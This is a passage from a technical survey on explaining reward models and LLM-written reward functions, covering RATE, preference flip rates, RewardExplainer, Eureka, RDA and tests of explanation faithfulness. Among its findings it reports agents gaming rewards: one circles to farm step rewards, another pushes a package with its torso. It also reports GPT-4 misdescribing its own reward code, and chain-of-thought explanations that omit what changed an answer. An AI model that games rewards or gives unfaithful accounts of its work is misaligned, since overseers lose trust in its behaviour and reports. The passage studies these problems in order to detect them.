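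*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) estimates this effect by having GPT-4o rewrite each response. For example, GPT-4o might be told to make a film review negative and change nothing else. It usually makes other changes anyway, such as correcting typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of cleaner spelling.

Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite back again and leave the original out of the comparison. Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of response y that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) one that lacks it. If the original has the attribute, the estimated effect is

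δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

If the original lacks it, the estimate is

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In both cases, δ is the reward for the version with the attribute minus the reward for the version without it. GPT-4o has edited both versions. RATE averages δ over the dataset.

One of their examples is a film review full of typos. They test whether starting with a vowel affects the reward a review gets from the reward model, though it presumably doesn't.

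| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points when the original is compared with the first rewrite, but to have no effect when the two rewrites are compared.

The cancellation relies on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o has to be as likely to fix a typo when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. The reward must also be a sum of one part that depends on the attribute and the qualities the rewriter leaves alone, A(w, z), and another that depends on the side effects, B(ξ). Here w is 1 or 0, z stands for the unchanged qualities, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the side effects present after the first and second rewrites. For an original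 with the attribute,

δ = [A(1, z) + B(ξ₂)] − [A(0, z) + B(ξ₁)]

The two B terms have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and leave A(1, z) − A(0, z), the effect of the attribute.

If only the second assumption fails, RATE still measures an effect of the attribute, but for text in the rewriter's polished style. For example, a reward model might reward friendliness only in responses without typos. Failure of the first assumption is more serious, and a sample in the paper's appendix seems to show it. GPT-4o was asked to make a response about a criminal justice degree negative, and it changed what the degree "is able to" provide into what it "is unable to" provide. The second rewrite changed this back. ArmoRM scored the original response 0.107, the first rewrite 0.039 and the second 0.109. RATE attributes the 0.07 difference between the rewrites to sentiment, but the edit changed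 the response's factual claims as well as its tone.

Reber and colleagues tested the method where they could predict the answer. They added typos to more and more of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. The simple average and the single rewrite both gave an increasingly negative effect of vowels, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. Next they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model and measured the effect of length on its output. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the simple average changed a lot and the single rewrite's estimate fell gradually, but RATE's again stayed near zero.

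On real reward models, the simple average gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias of reward models towards long responses may come mainly from biased measurement. One model they tested was designed to correct several supposed biases of another, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimates, it improved less on length than it first appeared to and may have started penalising complexity.

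These results depend on how GPT-4o lengthens a response. It could add padding or useful detail, and a reward model might score the two very differently. Some attributes also don't apply to some responses. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, GPT-4o produced "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues therefore read samples of the rewrites and keep only datasets where the attribute is well defined.

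### Which changes reverse a preference

RATE gives an average over many responses. A designer may instead want to know why the reward model scored one particular response above another. To find out, Jiang and colleagues edit both responses and check whether the preference reverses.

The method uses 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o finds the relevant words in the two responses. It then edits around those words to make the winning response worse on that attribute, and separately to make the losing response better. An edit that reverses the preference is a *counterfactual*, and one that doesn't is a *semifactual*. The share of comparisons that an attribute's edits reverse is its *preference flip rate*.

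Jiang and colleagues applied this method to three small reward models, and for one of them the results convincingly matched how it was trained. On a dataset about harmful requests, edits to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and refusal to answer reversed that model's preferences most often. It was the only one of the three trained on that dataset.

The method can reveal different reasons behind the same preference. Two of the models, which differed only in their training data, favoured a response that withheld details about the owner of a phone number. For one model, making the response less appropriate, relevant or assertive reversed the preference. For the other, only two of the five edits that lowered the score most reversed it, those to sensitivity and informativeness. The second model's preference therefore seems to depend more on privacy.

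It also exposed some undesirable preferences. In an example about betting on dog fights, one model scored the better response higher after an edit made it disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found that two larger 8-billion-parameter models also rewarded disrespectful edits.

Flip rates are harder to interpret than average effects because they depend on how close the original scores were. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 1 point reverses a preference with a margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 3. So an attribute can have a higher flip rate on one dataset than on another even if its effect on the score is the same.

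Sometimes no edit reverses the preference. The method found counterfactuals for both responses in 69% of comparisons about harmful requests, 80% of those about helpfulness and 33% of those in a dataset with much longer responses. Edits made by GPT-4o without a specified attribute did so in 22%, 21% and 4%. Part of this advantage comes from the instructions, because Jiang and colleagues told GPT-4o to edit each response in the direction that could reverse the preference but didn't do this for the baseline.

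Each edit is also a single rewrite, so the side effects that RATE tries to cancel remain. If GPT-4o also corrects typos, for example, the higher score for spelling can hide a reversal when the edit makes the winning response less helpful, or cause one when the edit makes the losing response more helpful.

### Comparing courses of action in control tasks

In control tasks, a *trajectory*, which is a sequence of states and actions, takes the place of a response. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert explain a learned reward by showing part of an agent's trajectory next to an alternative that starts in the same state. They also show the average reward for each. For example, if a car that drives straight gets 4 points and one that swerves gets 2, a user might guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

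There are far too many alternatives to show, so their method searches for the most useful ones. It favours trajectories that:

- receive a very different reward from the original but otherwise resemble it
- start in a state where the agent's choice matters
- are short, and likely for an agent trained on the same reward
- differ from the examples already shown

Wehner and colleagues ran their test in a grid representing a burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. An algorithm learned a reward function from 1,000 demonstrations. The researchers then trained a second network, as a stand-in for a human user, on 800 explanations and used it to predict the learned reward for new trajectories.

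Explanations from Wehner and colleagues' best search method led to much better predictions than randomly generated explanations did. Even so, the correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most about 36% of the variation. They suggest that the network may have had too few examples, that the 46 handmade features describing each trajectory may have left something out, or that the learned reward itself may have been noisy.

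The experiment used one reward function and no human users, and it tested only whether the explanations help predict the learned reward. Because the demonstrations came from an agent trained on a known reward, it could also have tested whether the explanations reveal where the learned reward differs from the known one.

Two trajectories usually differ in several ways. If a learned reward gave the delivery robot 24 for the path and 22 for the street, we would know which route scored higher but not how much of the gap came from safety. Rewriting one attribute at a time is meant to avoid this problem, but it works only for attributes that someone has thought to test.

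### Proposing explanations in words and testing them

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works without a fixed list of attributes. It trains a language model to read two responses and write short descriptions, called *mechanisms*, of what might have earned one of them the higher score, such as "Provides a step-by-step explanation of the solution process."

To test a mechanism, another language model adds it to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The first edit should raise the score and the second should lower it. The explainer first learns to imitate mechanisms written by GPT-4o. It then trains on pairs of mechanism sets in which the preferred set passed this test in both directions and the rejected set didn't.

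The evaluation used 300 new response pairs for each of three reward models, with three mechanisms per pair. In a separate check, a language model received the prompt, the two responses and one mechanism, and picked the response that should score higher if that mechanism were the only criterion. Its answer counted as correct if the reward model had scored that response higher. The table shows results for an explainer with 4 billion parameters.

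| Reward model | Measure | Contrastive explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Passed both edits | 21.1% | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| FsfairX | Identified the higher score | 74.5% | 74.6% | 91.6% |
| Skywork | Passed both edits | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.4% |
| Skywork | Identified the higher score | 72.1% | 79.2% | 86.2% |
| RM-Mistral | Passed both edits | 19.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
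| RM-Mistral | Identified the higher score | 73.7% | 76.9% | 86.8% |

Training the explainer on the results of the edits helped. Before that stage, it passed both edits 32%, 27% and 38% of the time on the three reward models, no better than GPT-4o. The trained explainer's advantage over GPT-4o on RM-Mistral held up when He and colleagues trained it with three different seeds.

More than half of the mechanisms still failed at least one edit. On FsfairX, the mechanisms identified the higher-scoring response 92% of the time but passed both edits only 48% of the time. A mechanism can identify the higher-scoring response by describing a real difference between the two responses, even if that difference did not cause the gap in score.

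The comparison with contrastive explanations is less fair than the one with GPT-4o. For the contrastive baseline, GPT-4o picked three of the 15 fixed attributes for each pair, and the evaluation treated them as mechanisms. But Jiang and colleagues designed their method to report which of many edits reverse a preference, not to guess three causes in advance.

Requiring success in both directions gives some protection against side effects. If the rewriter always tidies the text, the tidying raises the score in both edits, which helps a false mechanism pass the first test but makes it more likely to fail the second. A false mechanism can still pass both tests if the side effects depend on the direction of the edit. In one example, the prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed mechanism was answering directly before giving context. The edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" to a muddled response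 that mentioned cattle having wings, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The new sentence made the response more direct, but it also made the correct answer much clearer.

Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. In another example, two responses to a question about waves scored 4.6 and −4.2. The mechanism was that the higher-scoring response invited the user to say which type of wave they meant. Removing the invitation lowered that response's score by 0.3, less than 4% of the gap between the two. The mechanism passed, but most of the preference must have come from something else.

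He and colleagues also used the mechanisms to repair the reward models. From pairs where a reward model disagreed with people, they collected mechanisms that seemed unrelated to quality, such as padding, formal wording and precise statements of uncertainty. They added these features to the rejected responses in half of the training data, and trained the reward model to keep scoring the better response higher. A control model trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial features mislead a reward model.

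| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Edited data included |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of the improvement in every case. The edited responses added about 3 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral and 0.4 for Skywork. The paper's table gives no intervals for these figures. This is some evidence that the mechanisms identify real biases, but the effect is much smaller than a comparison with the original models would suggest.

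### Splitting the score over the network's layers

Researchers can also look inside the reward model. Nadaf's *reward-lens* uses the fact that the networks he tested build up their final internal state by addition. Each of their 32 layers contains an attention part, which moves information between words, and another part called an MLP, which processes the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final total:

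r = w · (starting state + output of part 1 + … + output of part 64) + b

Here w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. If we ignore a rescaling step just before the score, r is exactly the sum of the separate contributions from each part.

Nadaf tested whether large contributions indicate important parts by comparing the contributions with the results of *activation patching*. This method runs the network on the preferred response but replaces one part's output with its output for the other response. The rest of the network runs on the altered state, and the change in score measures the replacement's effect.

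He ranked the 64 parts by each measure and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

In the Skywork helpfulness example, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, the highest being 5.6 points. But replacing the first MLP's output changed the score most, by 30.3 points.

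A network with three parts illustrates two reasons why the exact split and the effect of an intervention can differ. Part A outputs 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. Part B doubles A's output. Part C is a backup that makes up any shortfall in B's output. The score is the sum of the three outputs, which for the preferred response is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3.

| Part | Contribution | Drop in score after replacement |
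|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Replacing A's output with 0 also reduces B's to 0, so the whole score falls to 0. Replacing B's output has no effect on the score because C compensates. Contributions measure what each part adds directly in one run of the network, whereas patching also includes the effects on later parts. Component Q-functions have a similar limitation to contributions. They sum exactly to the full Q-function under the current policy, but they don't show how the agent would adapt if the reward changed.

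Nadaf attributes the small effects of replacing late MLPs to this kind of redundancy. Redundancy can't explain the small effect of replacing the last MLP, because only the rescaling step and the score come after it. That effect may be small because of the rescaling or because of how the two quantities are measured.

The very large effects at the start of the network also need caution. The 30.3-point change is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness. Replacing an early part's output across a whole text can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. Nadaf's software includes a check for such states, but he doesn't report using it here.

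The evidence for the correlations is weaker than the paper's summary implies. Nadaf used about 695 preference pairs per model to measure how early in the network a preference forms, but each correlation in the table comes from a single pair. The means therefore average only three pairs per model, as he acknowledges in discussing the limitations. For ArmoRM on correctness, the correlation was 0.125 when computed from rankings and 0.42 when computed from the actual values. These results show that the two measures can disagree in real reward models, but not how often they do, and they come from one single-author preprint.

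The 64 parts are pieces of a network, not reward terms, so even a perfect account of what the last MLP does would not show whether the model rewards politeness. To study named qualities, Nadaf used pairs of texts that differ in a quality such as confidence to extract directions in the network's activity, then added those directions to its internal state. On Skywork, the directions for agreement, verbosity and confidence each raised the score.

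His tests with edited text suggested the opposite. Skywork gave lower scores to responses that were more sycophantic, longer or more confident. These tests are weak evidence because each used only two or three pairs, but the contradiction also casts doubt on the directions. Adding the direction for hedging raised the score almost as much as adding the one for confidence, although the two should be nearly opposite. The directions may share some other quality that the model rewards.

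### From the score to the trained policy

Suppose a designer finds that a reward model gives long responses an extra half point. The effect on a language model's response length also depends on how the language model is trained. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long response by exp(0.5 / β), if length is the only difference. A model that initially writes long responses half the time would write them 62% of the time at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

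The effect also depends on the starting model. If it writes long responses only once in a thousand times, the same half point at β = 0.1 raises their share to about 13%. In practice, the model may write too few of them during training to learn that they earn extra reward. A policy may also find kinds of response that no one tested the reward model on, and exploit a preference that the tests missed.

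Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a language model trained on that reward model. When He and colleagues repaired reward models, they tested them on benchmarks but didn't train a policy on them. As future work, Nadaf proposes removing a direction such as agreement from the weights that produce the score, then checking whether a policy trained on the edited model becomes less agreeable. This would be a retraining ablation for a learned reward.

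## Language models that write and explain reward functions

Some systems use a language model to write the reward function as ordinary program code with named terms. Anyone can read this code to see what it rewards, which isn't possible with a learned reward model. The language model then revises the code after seeing a summary of how training went, and it usually gives reasons for its changes, such as that one term had little impact. These reasons are causal claims, and a revision can improve the reward even if the claim behind it is false.

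### The loop in Eureka

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the loop that later systems build on. GPT-4 receives the code of a simulated environment, without its reward, and a short description of the task, such as making a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which must return the value of every term as well as the total. The system trains an agent on each reward and scores the agent on a separate performance measure, such as forward speed or success rate. GPT-4 then receives the best reward with a summary of the agent's training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search runs for five rounds.

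Ma and colleagues call this summary *reward reflection*. It lists each term's value at about ten points in training, with its maximum, mean and minimum, next to the performance measure and the length of the episodes. The prompt also tells GPT-4 how to interpret the figures:

- If success is always near zero, it should rewrite the whole reward.
- If a term's values are "near identical throughout", the agent can't optimise the term as written, so GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it.
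- If a term is much larger than the others, it should rescale it.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. To find out whether reward reflection contributed, Ma and colleagues ran a version that gave GPT-4 only the performance measure. They scored both versions on a scale where 0 is the score of an agent trained directly on the performance measure and 1 is the score of an agent trained on the experts' reward. Without reflection, the average score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%, and the drop was larger for robots with more complex movements.

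This is good evidence that feedback about individual terms helps GPT-4 write better rewards. But the ablation removed information from a prompt rather than a term from a reward, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 was right about what any particular term did.

### What a training log can show

Logging the value of each reward term makes some faults easy to see. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated reward that gave 0.02 for every step forward in a task that required finding a key and opening a door. The agent walked in circles, collecting a lot of reward but succeeding only about 5% of the time. A log reveals this fault by showing a high value for the movement term alongside a low success rate.

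Flat curves are harder to interpret. Suppose the delivery robot's reward has three more terms, and the robot has the option of cutting across a lawn:

- The *lawn penalty* takes off 8 points for using the lawn. The shortcut otherwise earns 10 for delivery, −1 for time, −1 for safety and 20 for uptime, but its bumps damage half the parcels.
- The *smoothness reward*, paid on delivery, is exp(−100 × jolt). The robot's average jolt is about 0.1, so the reward is about 0.00005.
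- The *receipt bonus* adds 0.5 for the receipt that the robot sends automatically after each delivery.

The log might look like this at four points in training, as the robot goes from mostly staying put to always taking the path. The last column gives undamaged deliveries per trip after retraining without that term.

| Average per trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Performance without the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
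| Undamaged deliveries | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | – |
| Uptime bonus | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Lawn penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Smoothness reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Receipt bonus | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Three of the terms are flat, each for a different reason. The uptime bonus is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice. The lawn penalty is zero because the robot learned to avoid the lawn before the first log entry. Without the penalty, the shortcut would total 28.5 and the path 24.5, so the robot would take the shortcut. The smoothness reward is flat because it is badly scaled. Halving the jolt would add less than 0.01 to the reward, but if the scaling factor were 5 instead of 100, the same change would raise the reward from 0.61 to 0.78.

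Eureka's advice on flat curves applies to all three terms. Rescaling is right for the smoothness reward, and discarding the uptime bonus would do no harm, but discarding the lawn penalty would cut performance by almost half.

A robot trained without the receipt bonus performs just as well as one trained with it. But the bonus has a 0.99 correlation with undamaged deliveries, because it rises as the robot makes more deliveries. A system that assigns credit by correlation, as MLREF does, would probably rate the bonus highly.

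Eureka's logs contain similar cases. In one task, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a target orientation as many times in a row as it can. GPT-4's first reward had a single term, for how close the object was to the target. The term's average value reached 0.31 by the second checkpoint and then hardly changed, while the number of consecutive successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Since the reward had no other terms, this one must have driven the improvement despite its flat curve. The average probably stayed flat because the hand gets a new target after each success, so a faster hand doesn't spend a larger share of its time close to a target. GPT-4 rated the term "mostly adequate" and kept it.

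GPT-4's explanation was less cautious for a humanoid learning to run. A posture term rewarded the height of the robot's torso, and its value was 3.26 at the first checkpoint and 3.27 at the last. On that basis, GPT-4 wrote that the term had "little impact on the learning process". But the figures appear to be averages per step, and the episodes grew from 32 steps to 136, so the posture reward for a whole episode would have risen from about 104 to 446. Like a positive constant, a reward of about 3.3 at every step gives the robot an incentive to prolong the episode, presumably by staying on its feet.

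GPT-4's conclusion may still have been correct. The speed term was also positive at every step and eventually exceeded 200, so it gave the robot a much stronger incentive to stay up. We can't tell from the log or from the next revision whether GPT-4 was right. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37 after GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added an energy penalty, but it made these changes together, and Eureka trains only one agent on each reward during the search.

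### Adding ideas, videos and new measures

Later systems give the language model more than a table of values. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write down a design idea before it writes each reward, and stores the idea with the code and results. It keeps every attempt in a tree, whereas Eureka keeps only the latest best reward in the prompt. RF-Agent chooses which attempt to develop next with Monte Carlo tree search, which balances high-scoring branches against rarely tried ones. The model can then change the terms or their weights, borrow terms from other successful rewards, reason from the history of one branch, or try something deliberately different.

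Gao and colleagues noticed that a model's stated idea for a reward function doesn't always match its code. The model may misdescribe what it wrote, or change the code while fixing an error. RF-Agent therefore has the model rewrite the idea from the finished code once that code runs. This should make the description match the code better, but it doesn't test how the reward terms affect the agent.

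RF-Agent and Eureka each tried 80 rewards per task on seven control tasks. With GPT-4o writing the rewards, RF-Agent's average score was 2.68 and Eureka's was 2.00, where 1 is again the score of the experts' reward. One task, opening a cabinet, accounts for most of that gap. On that task, training directly on the performance measure scored 0.04 and the experts' reward scored 0.11, so RF-Agent's 0.79 counts as 10.7 times the experts' improvement. Without this task, the averages are about 1.34 for RF-Agent and 1.19 for Eureka.

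A log of numbers also doesn't show what the behaviour looks like. Ma and colleagues replaced reward reflection with comments from a person who watched the humanoid run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait to that of Eureka's original best agent, although it was slightly slower.

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, automate this kind of inspection. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks and write a reward with a term for each. After training, GPT-5 watches videos of the agent, scores each subtask from 0 to 1, and describes what went wrong. RDA then uses these descriptions to revise the subtasks and the reward.

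In one task, a humanoid had to place both hands on a package and push it to a target. An early agent got the package there by leaning on it with its torso. The success rate didn't reveal this problem, but GPT-5 detected the leaning in the video and scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5. It then changed the code to multiply the pushing reward by the contact of whichever hand was touching the package less. Over further revisions, the agent's *alignment* score, which measures how well it follows the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's agent.

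Because of the multiplication, removing the hand-contact term later would still leave the robot with an incentive to use both hands.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA's average alignment was 0.70 and Eureka's was 0.47, while Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, the gap in alignment was smaller, at 0.95 against 0.87. An ablation on two tasks suggests that the videos make most of the difference. Starting from Eureka, Lee and colleagues added RDA's features one at a time, with three seeds for each version:

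| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With training resumed from the best earlier agent | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With video analysis as well | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The alignment scores came from GPT-4.1, which also rated videos against the instruction. RDA had chosen its rewards using a related language model's ratings of videos, so if both models miss the same faults, the scores will overstate how well the agents follow instructions. Ratings from people would be a stronger test.

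Watching the behaviour doesn't resolve every conflict between reward terms either. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball consistently kept the agent from exploring how to throw it. Lee and colleagues list such conflicts between earlier and later subtasks as a limitation.

Eureka and RF-Agent both need a person to supply the performance measure. LEARN-Opt, a system from 2025, has the language model derive its own measures from a description of the system and the task, and uses them to choose between rewards. Its developers report results comparable to or better than Eureka's with less prior information, but also that the average candidate reward fails, so the search needs several runs. Letting one model write both the reward and the measure also risks building the same misunderstanding into both. For example, if the model assumed the delivery robot's job was to make deliveries,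 damaged or not, its measure would give the street and the path the same score.

### One reward through three revisions

Wang and colleagues treat reward design as debugging. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent in a small grid has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a reward, an agent trains on it for 500 episodes, and automatic checks test for known faults. For example, an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% triggers a warning that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. If both figures are below 0.1, the checks warn that the reward may be too weak. Haiku revises the reward up to three times, and a new agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

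The paper follows one reward from a single seed:

| Version | Main features | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, 0.01 per step for holding the key | 29% |
| Second | No key-holding bonus; new bonus for getting further to the right | 67% |
| Third | Larger bonuses for the key and door; more bonuses for exploring | 78% |
| Final | No continuing bonuses for exploring; penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps | 99% |

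The key-holding bonus was plausibly a fault, because an agent that held the key for 25 steps earned as much from the bonus as from opening the door. Success more than doubled after Haiku removed it, but the same revision added a reward for moving right, which could have led the agent towards the door. The last increase, from 78% to 99%, could also have come from longer training, since the final agent trained for six times as many episodes as the others.

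Haiku may not have needed a diagnosis to remove the bonus. The first version's success rate was 29%, which wouldn't have triggered either warning under the paper's thresholds. A third check, for stalled learning, couldn't have applied because it requires more than 1,000 episodes. But the revision prompt always included a list of common mistakes, and the first item was an instruction not to add bonuses at every step.

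Experiments with different prompts support this interpretation. The table shows average success rates for DoorKey and KeyCorridor, another task in which the agent must complete a series of subgoals. Each average comes from nine or ten seeds.

| What the model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, one attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
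| The same figures and a list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The figures, the list and any specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Agents trained without a generated reward succeeded 2.3% of the time on DoorKey. The list of common mistakes seems to account for much of the gain from feedback, most clearly on KeyCorridor. Specific warnings added another 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but their benefit is uncertain because both 95% intervals include zero (−1.8 to 30.3 and −13.6 to 46.7, respectively).

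In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the same list and a full description of the environment for the first attempt, then measured how much revision changed the results on both tasks. Five of the six averages rose. Claude Opus 5's average on KeyCorridor, for example, rose from 84.2% to 99.9%, while Haiku's average on that task fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

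The warnings can also be wrong. Two running tasks had no definition of success, so their recorded success rate was always zero. Any reward that worked well therefore triggered the warning about collecting reward without doing the task, and Haiku responded by removing useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with checks on whether the return was falling or had stalled. This stopped the false alarms, but the revised rewards still did no better than a single attempt.

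### Better rewards without correct reasons

A search that keeps its best result can improve even if the reasons for each revision are worthless. If GPT-4's revisions were no better than fresh attempts, the best of the second batch of 16 would still beat the best of the first about half the time, and the best score so far could never fall.

Ma and colleagues tested whether extra attempts alone explained Eureka's progress. They had GPT-4 write 32 rewards at once, and the best of these did worse than Eureka did after two rounds of 16, so revising helped too. But in the second round, GPT-4's prompt also includes the code of a reward that worked, and GPT-4 could build on that code without understanding why it worked.

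Wang and colleagues tested a simpler search that relied on selection and simple figures, without specific warnings. Haiku wrote two rewards, the system kept the better one, and Haiku revised it twice. The number of training episodes equaled the maximum for the version with warnings. The simpler search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% with warnings. Neither difference was significant, but the results provide no evidence that the loop needed a specific diagnosis to find good rewards.

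In one of Eureka's logs, the reward improved although GPT-4's description of its change was wrong. After the first round of the object-turning task, GPT-4 added what it called a penalty for large angular velocities, to encourage stable spinning. The score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. But above a speed of 5, the penalty in the code is

exp(−10 × (speed − 5))

and at or below 5 it is zero. The penalty is therefore largest just above the threshold and then fades away:

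| Speed | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 5.01 | 0.90 |
| 5.1 | 0.37 |
| 5.5 | 0.007 |
| 10 | practically 0 |

The penalty is almost zero for the fast spinning that GPT-4 meant to discourage. The higher score may come from another effect of the penalty or from chance, since each score is based on one training run. A reader who trusted the explanation would believe that the agent had learned to avoid high speeds because the penalty for them was large.

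Testing whether the key-holding bonus did harm would require a retraining ablation that removed only that term from the first reward. A higher success rate would show that the bonus was harmful. Otherwise, Haiku's revision would still have been useful, but because of one of its other changes.

### Language models as explainers

Language models can also explain a finished agent to someone who did not help design its reward. Lu, Zhao and colleagues gave a language model the component values from a robot arm that picked up coloured cubes. The model put the values into words and answered questions about them. They gave examples of this but did not measure how often the answers were right.

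A written summary can omit information that the chart shows. "It chose the blue cube for its colour" is a fair short answer, but it leaves out the shape term, which favoured the red cube. The chart alone also doesn't show whether a component value is accurate, so a language model given the values of an HRA agent could describe rewards that the agent will never collect.

TalkToAgent (2025) lets a language model choose among several explanation methods. Separate copies of the model interpret the user's question, write and debug any code it requires, check the output and explain the result. Users can ask which inputs mattered, what outcome the agent expects, or what would have happened if it had behaved differently. Its developers tested it on an agent controlling four connected water tanks and assessed the explanations qualitatively. They also found that the system usually chose the right method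 for a question and that debugging reduced how often its code failed. These two results show that the system can run a suitable analysis, but it could still explain a correct analysis in a misleading way.

AXIS, presented at the AAMAS conference in 2026, lets a language model run its own experiments in a simulator before it explains an agent's behavior. To explain why a self-driving car changed lanes, for example, the model can simulate what would have happened if another car had behaved differently or had not been there. It can run several rounds of these simulations and then combine the results into an explanation.

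AXIS's developers tested it with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model rated how correct the explanations seemed and used them to predict the cars' goals and next actions. AXIS's explanations were rated more correct than the alternatives with all five models, and they improved the prediction of goals with four. Predictions of actions were about as accurate as before. The ratings measure only how correct the explanations appear to a language model, while the predictions were checked against what the cars actually did.

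AXIS changes one circumstance in the simulator and observes the outcome, which provides evidence that a training log doesn't contain. But the cars keep their trained policies throughout, so the results don't show how they would drive after training on a different reward.

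## Testing whether an explanation matches the causal effect

A language model's explanation of a reward can sound right but be wrong about causes. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on models' explanations of their own answers, and their methods could help test explanations of reward terms.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents the reasoning of the model it describes. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adopts this definition of faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg. For an explanation of reward terms to be faithful, its causal claims must agree with the results of interventions, such as retraining without a term.

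Suppose a language model reads the delivery robot's log and writes that the uptime bonus mattered most and safety hardly at all, because the robot earned 20 points for uptime and lost 1 on safety. The figures are correct and the argument is easy to follow, but the retraining ablations showed the opposite.

Names are one source of such mistakes, because a name describes what the programmer intended, which may differ from what the code does. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a random whole number. randomNum(10, 2) can return anything from 2 to 11, but Google's language model Gemma-3-27B got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Names in reward code can mislead in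 the same way. In Eureka, GPT-4 wrote a "penalty" for fast spinning that almost vanished at high speeds, although the name suggests it would grow with speed.

A model can also infer a cause from curves that rise together, such as those for the delivery robot's receipt bonus and its undamaged deliveries. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the same problem in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The reasoning may correlate strongly with the answer even if the model took the answer straight from the prompt. To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, one can alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

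A model that has been shown a result can produce an explanation to fit it. For example, *Synthesize and Reward* says one benchmark score rose without the tool-argument reward because the trained model went back to calling tools aggressively. That may be right, but if the score had fallen, worse arguments would have explained that just as naturally. Because either result would have been easy to explain, the one that occurred gives the explanation little support. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) guards against a related problem. It trains a language model to explain another agent's decisions, but withholds each decision so that the model can't simply restate it.

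### Reasons that leave out what changed the answer

To test a model's explanation of its own answer, researchers usually ask the same question with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

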